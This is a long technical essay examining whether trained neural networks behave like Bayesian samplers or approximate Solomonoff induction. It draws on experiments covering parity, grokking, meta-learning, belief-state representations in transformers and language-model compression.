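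A computer can find the set without trying every possible set. Let sᵢ be 1 if the i-th bit belongs to the set and 0 if not. Each example then gives a linear equation in which only whether a sum is odd or even matters. For example, suppose the three-bit inputs 110, 011 and 100 all have the label 1. The equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₃ = 1, and the label is the parity of the first and third bits. With 51 unknowns, slightly more than 51 examples are usually enough, and solving the equations takes roughly 130,000 steps.

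Gradient descent has trouble finding the set because a predictor that misses even one of the ten bits does no better than chance, like the circuits that were too small for parity.

We can also calculate how little the gradient reveals. Write the bits and labels as +1 and −1, so that the label is the product of the ten bits, χ_S(x), where S is the right set. Let f(x) be the network's output and g(x) the rate at which it changes with some weight. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for that weight is

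average of f·g − average of χ_S·g.

Only the second term depends on S. The products for any two different sets are uncorrelated, so g cannot be strongly correlated with many of them. The squares of its correlations with all possible products add up to the average of g². Since 12.8 billion sets share this total, the typical signal is at most about 1/113,000 of the typical size of g. A learner that estimates the gradient from a sample needs about 13 billion examples to reduce the noise to that size. This limit applies only to learners that sample or round, as real ones do, because an infinitely precise gradient would still contain the signal.

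Networks can nonetheless learn parities of a few bits. A commenter on Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay discussed below, summarises research in which networks learned the parity of k bits out of n in close to n^k steps. The commenter also relays an explanation of how gradients reveal the relevant bits. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weights of 1 and outputs the sum of its inputs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is nonzero only when most inputs are +1, so it depends on a majority vote, which is slightly correlated with products of a few bits. With 51 inputs and a two-bit parity, the gradients on the two relevant weights differ from the rest by about 0.06, and sampling noise falls to that level after about 150 examples. With a ten-bit parity, the difference is about 0.0000016, and sampling noise takes some 200 billion examples to fall to that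 level.

Intermediate targets can make such problems much easier. The same commenter recalls a task whose label was the parity of k simple judgements about images. A network trained only on the final label stopped learning at around k = 4, but one that was also given the answer to a single judgement as a target could reach k = 20. Vaintrob also expects that a network that has learned some language and logic could solve parity efficiently, though by a less direct method than the prior would favour.

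Furman gives another example where training would fail to find a solution that the prior favours. Suppose a cipher with a secret 128-bit key produces the labels. A large network could store the key and run the cipher, and a Bayesian learner would almost certainly identify the key after about 140 one-bit labels. But if training could find the key in a reasonable time, it would break the cipher. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can do this, so the example shows a limit on all practical learners. Parity shows more clearly where gradient descent itself fails, because a different and equally practical method solves it easily.

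### Is a trained network like a random draw?

Ordinary training data may be much easier for gradient descent to learn than parities and ciphers. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared neural network training to Bayesian sampling on ordinary tasks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each learned to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained it a million times from different random weights, stopping each time when it classified every training image correctly, and recorded how it labelled the same 100 test images.

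There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images. Mingard and colleagues wanted to know how often each labelling would come up if they drew weights at random and kept only those that fit the training images. They couldn't do this directly, so they estimated it with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide.

The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the probability under each method, and the two probabilities for each labelling were typically within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for trained networks and 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian estimate. The correlation also held for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews, and several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because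 of the bias in the parameter-function map, and that the optimiser makes a smaller difference. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had earlier found similar agreement on a Boolean function, though they noted possible signs that SGD sometimes departs from Bayesian sampling.

The agreement across hundreds of labellings may mean little more than that both methods tended to misclassify the same images. Under both methods, errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a labelling's probability can be approximated from 100 separate error rates, one per image. The agreement is still evidence for the behaviour claim on these tasks, but not for the mechanism claim.

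Chiang and colleagues actually drew weights at random until a draw fitted the training data, a method called guess and check, and reported that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that this result holds with a different loss function but not with an architecture that lacks the usual simplicity bias, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. But Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that guess and check did worse than SGD, and argued that the choice of initialisation and loss normalisation explained Chiang and colleagues' result.

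In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data mattered. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while a later study that favoured random sampling had used far more. Guess and check cannot be used with the larger datasets, because with ten kinds of image, a random guesser would get even 30 labels right only once in 10³⁰ attempts.

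Pakman and colleagues applied the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists designed to count rare states, to small networks in which each weight is +1 or −1. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time, and the more often it has reached a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it is to return there. The strength of the penalty needed to even out the visits shows how common each combination is. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for their basic network. The "random" column gives the most common test accuracy among weights that fit the training data.

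| Data | Training examples | Random | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. In their experiments, the accuracy gap between the random and trained solutions does generally shrink in percentage points, but such a gap tends to shrink anyway as both methods approach 100 per cent. On MNIST, the random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio falls from about 1.7 to 1.4. It is therefore unclear whether the two methods would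 converge with more data. The experiments also use binary weights, which may behave differently from ordinary ones.

The architecture affects the comparison too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) examines matrix factorisation, a simplified setting for studying deep networks. There, guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper, while gradient descent does well throughout.

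Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random solutions can generalise when weights vary continuously, which extends the earlier result of Buzaglo and colleagues. Suppose a network of width w and depth d closely approximates the true function. Then a larger network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn at random from those that fit n examples, has an error of at most about

wdWD/n,

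leaving out constants and logarithms. If W is 1,000 and D is 10, the larger network has about ten million weights. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 can do the task, wdWD is only 300,000. So random solutions start to generalise with far fewer examples than the number of weights would suggest.

This theorem does not establish whether training finds such solutions, and for parity, training may not. A single layer of ten hidden units can compute the parity of ten bits, so the theorem applies. A randomly chosen large network that fits enough examples will almost certainly have learned the rule, but gradient descent has almost no signal to guide it there. The random learner is infeasible to run, as Madhow and Wang acknowledge, but it helps separate the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's.

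### Cold posteriors

There is also evidence that Bayesian sampling can do worse than ordinary training. A posterior can be given a temperature T, so that each weight setting w has a probability proportional to

e^(−U(w)/T),

where U combines the loss on the training data with a term for the prior. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient steps described earlier, can sample from this posterior. A lower temperature means less noise and a stronger preference for the best-scoring weights. If one setting is twice as probable as another at T = 1, it is 1,024 times as probable at T = 0.1.

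In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that networks sampled at T = 1 predicted worse than networks trained with SGD, and that lowering the temperature improved the sampled networks' predictions. People call this the cold-posterior effect. If the effect is general, we can't explain a trained network's success by saying that it resembles a correct Bayesian sample. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel's group found larger differences between the two methods than earlier work had, and that the group sampled networks of finite width instead of using the infinite-width formula.

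The explanation is disputed. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used a more exact sampler, which needed much more computation, and attributed most of the effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of images. Hänni adds that, in any practical amount of time, a noisy sampler on a large network might just move from its starting point to a nearby good fit and stay there. It would then be a local learner too, and its results would be weak evidence about the true posterior.

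Together, these experiments suggest that the prior shapes much of what small and very wide networks learn from simple images. They don't support treating gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler in general. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for networks of realistic size, and each way of approximating it has produced a somewhat different answer.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

Furman argues in a January 2026 essay that a connection with Solomonoff induction could hold despite these differences. He proposes that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple algorithms that explain the data. A program, in his sense, is a solution built from simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. He thinks gradient descent may find such solutions in a different way from Solomonoff induction. He presents this as a hypothesis that many researchers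 already hold informally, and considers the algorithms that people have found inside trained networks its best evidence.

His main example is a small transformer that learns to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trains on about 30 per cent of them. It soon gets all of these right but does no better than chance on the rest, presumably because it has memorised each answer separately. If training continues, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps from chance to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

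In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network does the addition:

1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113. It uses several circles, each with its own whole number k, called a frequency.
2. It combines the two inputs with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives it the position of a + b on each circle.
3. It scores every possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the frequencies.

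For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer 37 scores 1 and 36 scores 0.998, so a little noise could make 36 score higher. If the network also uses frequencies 35 and 52, they add −0.37 and −0.97 to the score for 36, which brings its total to −0.34, while the total for 37 is 3.

The researchers found each part of this algorithm in the weights and confirmed its role by removing it. This is direct evidence about the mechanism, which the comparisons with Bayesian sampling can't provide. The circular pattern appears only at about the time the network begins to generalise. Furman attributes the change to weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero. Once the network has memorised the answers, the training loss can hardly fall any further, but weight decay still pushes the network towards a solution that needs smaller weights. The stored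 answers fade shortly after the general algorithm forms.

This algorithm is probably not the shortest program for the task. On most machines, it would be shorter to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. But training can build the trigonometric method gradually, because a single frequency gives the right answer a slight edge and each additional one widens it. Vaintrob and his collaborators see something similar in networks that learn related algebraic operations. These networks seem to add up many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance. Parity can't be built up this way, because a partial solution to it does no better than chance.

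Modular addition is a toy problem, and Furman accepts that such clean results are rare. His main example from a realistic model is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers traced a car detector back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. He argues that most networks may look messy only because current tools are limited, since a neuroscientist studying a games console one transistor at a time would also miss its program. That is possible, but it would make a failure to find algorithms only weak evidence against the thesis.

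Furman leaves two large problems open. The first is how a network represents a program. Programs are discrete but weights change smoothly, so if we gradually change the weights of a network that contains some subroutine until they match those of one that lacks it, there is no natural point at which the subroutine disappears. Comparing outputs doesn't show which program a network implements either, because a complete table of sums and the trigonometric method give the same answers. He hopes that singular learning theory will help to define a network's "effective program".

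The second problem is that known methods for approximating Solomonoff induction take exponential time, so if training does something similar, we need to know why it is so much faster. Furman suggests looking at the paths training can take from one function to another. For the usual losses, moving a network's outputs in a straight line towards the correct ones would lower the loss all the way. But training can change outputs only through the weights, so the parameter-function map determines which of these routes are available. If simple programs tend to lie on the way to more complicated ones, training could build solutions up in stages. He calls this idea speculative.

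### Objections to the word and the thesis

A commenter with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory objected that "program synthesis" already refers to practical techniques for generating programs from specifications or examples, and suggested "program induction" instead. The commenter also thought the main claim added little to the familiar observation that programs are elaborate curves, so learning a program is a kind of curve-fitting.

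Furman replied that he was making a less obvious claim, that deep learning looks like ordinary curve-fitting but behaves like a search over nearly all efficient programs, with a preference for simple ones. Polynomial regression also fits curves, but it searches a narrow class of functions that somebody chose in advance. He preferred the word "synthesis" because he thinks networks construct programs instead of going through a list of them. The commenter pointed out that going through a list is a standard synthesis technique, and the first one taught in their adviser's course.

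After rereading the essay with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis", the commenter understood the claim but was surprised that anyone doubted it, because they found it hard to see what else a network could be doing. They expected networks to find fairly simple solutions, though not the simplest. Furman answered that many machine-learning researchers still regard networks as opaque function approximators. But if almost any solution made of reusable parts counts as a program, the thesis rules out very little. Testing it would require defining effective programs and measuring their complexity before training.

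Another commenter, Artemy, noted that a network with its weights is already a program, and that all networks of one design and precision have the same length. He suggested that Furman meant simple functions. Furman replied that two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training, because their gradients differ. Training depends on the network's current implementation of a function, whereas the function's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the shortest possible one. This reply brings Furman's thesis closer to Hänni and Vaintrob's objection. He also guessed that a Bayesian account with random weights might be about 80 per cent of the story, and agreed that the rest requires an account of how training proceeds.

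### From a prior to a path

A prior cannot explain the delay in grokking. The training data are the same before and after the jump, so the Bayesian posterior favours the same solution throughout. The delay must therefore come from how training moves through the weights. The free-energy formula described earlier also predicts switches between solutions, but typically from simpler solutions to better-fitting ones as the number of examples grows. In grokking, the number of examples stays fixed and the network goes from a large store of memorised answers to a compact rule.

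Work on training stages supplies part of the missing explanation. Furman points to research on "leap complexity", which concerns how many new inputs a learner has to pick up at once. Suppose again that each bit is +1 or −1. To learn the target x₁x₂x₃, the learner must discover all three bits together. With x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, it can find x₁ first, use it to find x₂, and then find x₃. The second target takes longer to write down but is easier for gradient descent to learn when the three bits are hidden among many others. A prior that favours short descriptions would favour the first.

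A theory of learning needs predictions like this, because anyone can calculate the leaps before training begins. But so far it applies to artificial functions of random bits. For images or text, nobody has a list of the intermediate steps needed to calculate the leaps, and researchers mostly identify the stages by watching a network train.

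## Do trained networks predict as a Bayesian mixture would?

A trained language model that reads three English words with their French translations can often translate a fourth, which is an example of in-context learning. There is a proof that the ideal network would predict as a Bayesian mixture does when learning in context, but there is no such proof for training itself. In simple environments, researchers can also calculate the mixture's predictions exactly and compare them with a real network's.

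### From log loss to a mixture

The proof applies to networks trained on many environments, a set-up known as memory-based meta-learning. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes it as a loop. In each round, the training program clears the network's internal state, draws sequences from randomly chosen environments, and takes a gradient step that lowers the log loss on them. The network receives no label identifying the environment.

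Let p(τ) be the chance of drawing environment τ, and p(x | τ) the chance that τ generates the sequence x. The training sequences then follow the distribution

ξ(x) = Σ p(τ) p(x | τ), summed over all environments τ.

If a network gives x the probability π(x), its average log loss is

average of −log ξ(x) + average of log( ξ(x)/π(x) ).

The first term does not depend on the network. The second, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only if π and ξ are the same. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts exactly as ξ does. By the ordinary rules of probability, ξ gives the next symbol the probability

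ξ(next | past) = Σ p(τ | past) p(next | τ, past).

This is a Bayesian mixture over environments, with p(τ) as its prior. The best network must predict as if it had calculated how credible each environment is, although the training program never does this calculation.

For example, suppose each training sequence comes from a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the network has just read heads, heads, heads, tails. Out of 60,000 training sequences, about 3,000 begin this way, and about 2,000 of those continue with heads. The prediction with the lowest average loss is therefore 2/3, which matches the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k = 3 heads in n = 4 tosses. If the network predicted 3/4, the observed frequency of heads, its average loss at this point would be about 0.025 bits higher. The prior comes from the choice of training coins. With the two coins from the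 earlier example, which land heads 25 and 75 per cent of the time, the right prediction after the same four tosses would be 0.70.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such networks as amortising Bayesian inference. The computationally demanding work happens during training, which turns a hard inference problem into one of fitting a function to data. The trained network then only has to compute that function.

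The proof assumes that the network has enough capacity to represent the mixture. To predict 20 tosses exactly, for example, the network must distinguish 210 combinations of toss count and head count. The proof also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss. Grau-Moya and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic and remark that the conclusion is a tautology once we grant them.

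The amount of data matters too, because the loss on a finite training set is lowest for a network that reproduces the frequencies in that set. If a network is trained on only 10,000 sequences of 20 tosses, most sequences with a fair mix of heads and tails will occur at most once. A network with the lowest possible training loss would therefore identify such a training sequence from its first dozen or so tosses and predict the rest from what it had memorised.

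Finally, the test sequences must come from the same distribution as the training sequences, because training does not constrain what the network predicts after a sequence that never occurs in the training data. How much the predictions worsen when any of these conditions is not quite met is a separate question, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines the robustness of learned predictors.

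### Recurrent networks and exact Bayesian agents

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs with exact Bayesian solutions on 14 families of tasks. In ten, the network predicted draws from a source with unknown parameters, such as a biased coin or a bell curve. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the network repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. To do well, it had to balance learning about both machines against playing the one that looked better. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks for each family.

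The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agents. For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues measured the total divergence between the two sets of predictions over an episode. For the bandits, they compared rewards, since different strategies can be equally good. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the Bayesian solution. The networks still matched it closely in sample episodes of 30 steps, though they had trained on episodes of only 20.

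Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal workings of the LSTM and the Bayesian agent using the concept of simulation from computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if we can translate each state of B into a state of A so that, given the same inputs, their states continue to match and they produce the same outputs. On the coin task, for instance, the Bayesian agent's state is just the numbers of heads and tails so far. The researchers trained small networks to translate the LSTM's states into the Bayesian agent's and vice versa.

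Translating the LSTM's states into Bayesian ones worked well, but the reverse translation did not always give accurate outputs. The researchers suspect that the LSTMs keep unnecessary information. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the Bayesian agent in the same state, because the counts are the same, but they may leave the LSTM in two different states. A translation from the Bayesian state cannot produce both.

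The successful translation, from LSTM states to counts, is weaker evidence for the mechanism claim than it may seem. A recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after every history, so a flexible translator can often work out the counts from that state. Mikulik and colleagues found that the states of trained networks often matched no more closely than those of untrained ones. If the counts can be recovered and the two agents behave alike, the translated outputs will also agree, however the LSTM reaches its predictions. The reverse translation is closer to an intervention, because the LSTM has to predict from a state worked out from the counts alone. The match in this direction was imperfect.

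### Training on random programs

The proof suggests a way to approximate Solomonoff induction. Feeding coin flips to a universal machine samples programs from the universal prior. If these programs are the environments, Solomonoff's mixture minimises the loss. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this, keeping the computation finite by running each program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and stopping it after 256 output symbols. The ideal network would therefore learn a computable, truncated version of Solomonoff induction, which approaches the full version as the limits rise.

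They wrote their programs in BrainPhoque, a tiny language they designed so that any random string of instructions is a valid program. Its seven instructions move along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, repeat a block, and print. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, recurrent networks with a stack or a tape, and transformers, each in three sizes and from three random starts. Every network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million in all. They mainly measured regret, the network's log loss minus that of a predictor that knows the true source.

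Because nobody can calculate Solomonoff's predictions, Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on variable-order Markov sources, for which the ideal predictor is known. In such a source, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and the values of those bits determine how many of them matter. For example, a source might produce a 1 90% of the time after a 0, 20% of the time after 01, and 60% of the time after 11. These rules form a tree. There are 458,330 trees that use at most the last five bits, and they allowed trees that use up to 24. Context tree weighting calculates the exact Bayesian mixture over all of them.

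On this source, the largest transformer's regret matched that of context tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came close. The simple recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst. When plotted, the transformer's predictions overlap the exact ones, which Grau-Moya and colleagues take as a sign that the transformer implements a mixture over trees. This is good evidence that it predicts as the mixture would, but how it does so remains open, since even context tree weighting counts what followed each recent context and combines the counts by a short recursive formula, rather than going through the trees one by one.

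The second source mixed the 15 tasks that Delétang and colleagues had used to study the Chomsky hierarchy. Each sequence contained questions and answers from one task, so the network had to infer the task, such as reversing strings or adding numbers, from the examples. The largest transformer performed best by a clear margin. Delétang and colleagues' transformers had failed many of these tasks, but they were tested on longer inputs than they were trained on, while here the training and test sequences were the same length.

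For random programs, the only available comparison was an upper limit on Solomonoff induction's loss. Grau-Moya and colleagues took the program that had generated each sequence, deleted the instructions that had no effect, and counted log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, for each remaining instruction. If 30 instructions remain, the limit is about 84 bits. Guessing uniformly among the 17 possible symbols would give a loss of about 1,046 bits over 256 symbols. All the networks had a lower loss than the limit, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. They may still have done worse than Solomonoff induction, because the limit counts only one of the programs that print each sequence. If a thousand programs of that length print the same sequence, Solomonoff induction's true loss is about 10 bits below the limit.

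The networks' regret also rose with the length of the generating program, as Solomonoff's theory predicts. This is one of the few direct comparisons between program length and a network's errors. But longer programs were also rarer in training, since each extra instruction makes a program about seven times less likely. Any learner that does worse on rare cases would show the same pattern. Changing the sampling so that certain long programs come up as often as short ones could separate the two explanations. If the networks then did equally well on both, the preference for short programs would have come from the data and not from the networks.

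Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the program-trained networks on the other two sources. The transformers transferred best to the 15 tasks, although the gain in accuracy was small, and the LSTMs transferred best to the Markov source. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions deteriorated quickly after symbol 256 on all three sources, and their regret was often ten times that of the other networks. The LSTMs performed best on these longer sequences. An ideal mixture would have kept improving with more symbols, but the networks had not been trained to predict past symbol 256, and the position signals discussed earlier may have hurt the transformers most. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have anything like Solomonoff induction's universality.

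### Which programs to train on

Only about 0.02 per cent of Grau-Moya and colleagues' random programs printed anything irregular. Instructions can be sampled unevenly without losing universality, as with Sterkenburg's biased coin. A sampler that imitated the interesting programs raised their share to 2.5 per cent, but the reported networks had trained on the uniform samples.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) let a second network choose the programs. This generator writes programs in a similar language, and a learner trains to predict their output. Both start from random weights. The researchers track how the learner's weights have changed over the second half of the run so far, and reward the generator for programs whose output would push the weights strongly along the same line. Programs that the learner has mastered hardly push the weights at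 all, and random noise pushes them in unrelated directions, so neither earns much reward. Rewarding the generator for difficult output would not work, because it could just insert random bytes.

The learner never trains on natural data, yet its predictions of text, images, speech and music improve steadily with computing power C. The loss follows a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

The rate of improvement, α, was comparable to published figures for networks trained directly on natural data, but a similar rate does not imply a similar loss. Cowsik and colleagues expect E, the floor that the loss approaches, to be higher for their networks, because self-play cannot teach a network the facts of a particular world.

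Networks trained on a fixed universal prior improved far more slowly than the self-play networks. Cowsik and colleagues sampled 164 million programs from this prior and found arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but no Fibonacci or geometric sequences. The self-play generator had produced both by its 512th round. Networks trained on the fixed prior also showed little in-context learning, while the self-play networks learned from examples to reverse strings and look up paired items almost perfectly. When learning to add bytes, one self-play network first copied earlier bytes, then made less confident predictions after several mistakes. It began to get the lower half of each sum right after about four examples, and the upper half after eight.

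These networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used the loss on text and DNA to choose training settings, so the natural data had some influence. Still, samples from the universal prior were a poor choice of training data with realistic computing power, even though unlimited training on them would produce a truncated Solomonoff predictor. Self-play does better by changing the data distribution during training. If the resulting learner approximates any Bayesian mixture, it is one that nobody can write down in advance.

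### Beliefs in the activations

So far, the evidence mostly concerns predictions. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Adam Shai and colleagues, 2024) looks inside transformers trained on the output of a hidden Markov process. Such a process moves between hidden states and prints symbols that give evidence about which state it is in. Suppose state A prints a 1 nine times in ten, state B prints a 1 one time in ten, and the process switches state with probability 0.1 after each symbol. An observer who starts undecided and sees a 1 should assign probability 0.90 to the process having been in A. Allowing for a possible switch, the probability that it is now in A is 0.82, so the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.756. If the observer sees a second 1, the probability of A rises to about 0.88, after again allowing for a switch.

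The belief is a point on a line when there are two hidden states and a point in a triangle when there are three. In the triangle, the beliefs produced by all possible histories can form a fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated these beliefs for a three-state process and fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the three probabilities. The points they recovered reproduced the fractal. A linear map only takes weighted sums, so it can compute much less of the belief itself than the flexible translators Mikulik and colleagues used.

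Some of this structure might be there only because the network needs it to predict the next symbol. Shai and colleagues used another process that helps rule this out. It generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats. For an observer who knows where each cycle starts, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the first bit still matters for predicting the third. Different ideal beliefs can therefore give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs too, although they had to combine the activations of several layers.

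Piotrowski, Riechers, Filan and Shai (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, investigated how a network calculates such beliefs. The textbook method updates the belief one symbol at a time, but an attention layer handles all earlier symbols in parallel. They derived from this constraint what a one-layer transformer should do instead, and predicted its attention pattern and the arrangement of its activations in detail. The layer performs a partial Bayesian update, which any later layers refine. In this case the network approximates the ideal predictions by a recognisably different calculation.

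*Neural Networks Leverage Nominally Quantum and Post-quantum Representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extended the work to recurrent networks. Some processes have no exact model with finitely many ordinary hidden states, but have a compact one that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. Recurrent networks and transformers trained on such processes both learned the compact form, with much the same geometry. So even when the activations track a belief, that belief need not be a list of probabilities over ordinary hypotheses.

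*Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (Shai et al., 2026) studies data with several hidden parts. If there are five parts with three states each, they have 243 possible combinations. Representing a probability for every combination takes 242 numbers, because the probabilities add up to one, while representing separate beliefs about each part takes only ten. The transformers learned separate beliefs, which lose no information if the parts are independent given what the network has read. When the parts were not independent, the networks still favoured separate beliefs early in training, although this made their predictions worse. This is a specific departure from the exact mixture, and it can be tested on other data with known parts.

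There is also a purely mathematical argument that attention is Bayesian. Attention weights are positive and add up to one, so we can read them as probabilities that each earlier position holds the relevant information. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) identifies assumptions under which this reading is exact and attention's output is the average value that a Bayesian would expect. It also shows that a correct average doesn't guarantee good predictions. Suppose two positions are equally likely to be the right one, and their values are +1 and −1. The average is 0, just as it would be if the network were certain of a position with value 0. The paper splits the excess log loss into a part due to information lost in averaging and a part due to later layers making poor use of the information that remains.

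### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, apply the meta-learning argument to language models. They review earlier theory and experiments, and argue that predicting the next token across many kinds of text implicitly trains a model to infer the current task from its context. On this view, novels, computer programs and chat logs correspond to the coins.

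But the prior such a model learns depends on how common each kind of text is. A nursery rhyme that appears on a million web pages gets more weight than a shorter piece of text that appears on none. The argument therefore supports a Bayesian mixture over sources of human text. It supports Solomonoff induction only if that mixture is broad enough to cover most programs and roughly favours the short ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues regard this difference from Solomonoff's prior as a practical advantage, since human text is much closer to the tasks people care about than the output of random programs.

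In *Transformers as Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock hypothesize that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing sequence prediction method. They weigh existing evidence for and against this hypothesis and describe alternatives. Young has since extended his criticism of plain Solomonoff induction as a model of training to this line of work.

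Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei (2025) claim to prove the connection in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. They treat reducing loss during training as a search for shorter programs. Any method that outputs probabilities, including the coin-flip counter, can serve as part of a compression program, and lowering its log loss makes the compressed data shorter. The link between loss and compression therefore does not show that language models weigh programs by length.

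Wan and Mei also ran an experiment, reasoning that a model would learn most from examples it found hard to predict. They chose prompt examples for which the model had little confidence in the right answer. On several text-classification tasks, these prompts gave better accuracy than prompts made of high-confidence examples, especially with smaller models. But an older and simpler idea predicts the same result. In active learning, engineers have long chosen training examples that a model is unsure about, since it has little to gain from cases it already gets right. The experiment therefore supports a useful method but doesn't favour Solomonoff's theory over its rivals.

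*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises the same objection about predictive success in general, calling such success "compatible with, but not diagnostic of, Solomonoff-like induction". Any good general predictor has to exploit statistical regularities such as common words and repeated phrases. A model that does so, or that prefers strings a standard compression program can shrink, is doing something Solomonoff induction requires, but many other methods do it too.

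Perhaps the most striking evidence for the stronger claim is that a language model can compress images and audio better than formats designed for them. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) reports that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG. It compressed speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC. Chinchilla's figures exclude the size of the model itself, which is far larger than the files.

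A universal predictor would transfer in this way, but so might a mixture over text sources that had learned a few general patterns, such as that the next value is usually close to recent ones. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw text, image or audio data, and on combinations of these. The small models could handle several kinds of data if trained on them, but they generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not trained on. That fits a mixture over the training sources better than a universal predictor. Larger models may come closer to universality, or their training text may cover more of the patterns that images and speech contain, and we cannot distinguish these explanations from compression scores alone.

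## Where should an approximate Bayesian predictor fail, and do networks fail there?

A trained network never quite reaches the lowest possible log loss, so it can at best approximate the Bayesian mixture over its training environments. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng prove that a predictor whose overall log loss is very close to the mixture's is nearly as reliable on average, but can still predict terribly in a rare environment.

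### A budget of errors

Suppose a network's total log loss per sequence is, on average, η bits higher than the mixture's, and let w be the share of training sequences that come from one environment. Li and Teng measure the network's squared error in that environment. At each position, they square the gap between the predicted and true probability of every possible next symbol, and they add up these squares over the whole sequence. For example, giving a probability of 1/2 to a bit that is certain to be 0 adds 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 to the total.

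For the exact mixture, the expected total is at most 0.69 × log₂(1/w), however long the sequence is. If an environment supplies about one training sequence in a million (w = 2^(−20)), the mixture's error there is at most about 14. For the network, the limit is roughly

1.1 × ( log₂(1/w) + η/w ).

Even if η is only 0.01 bits, η/w is 10,486, and the limit rises to about 11,500. But averaged over all environments, weighted by how often each occurs in training, the network's error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η, or about 0.007.

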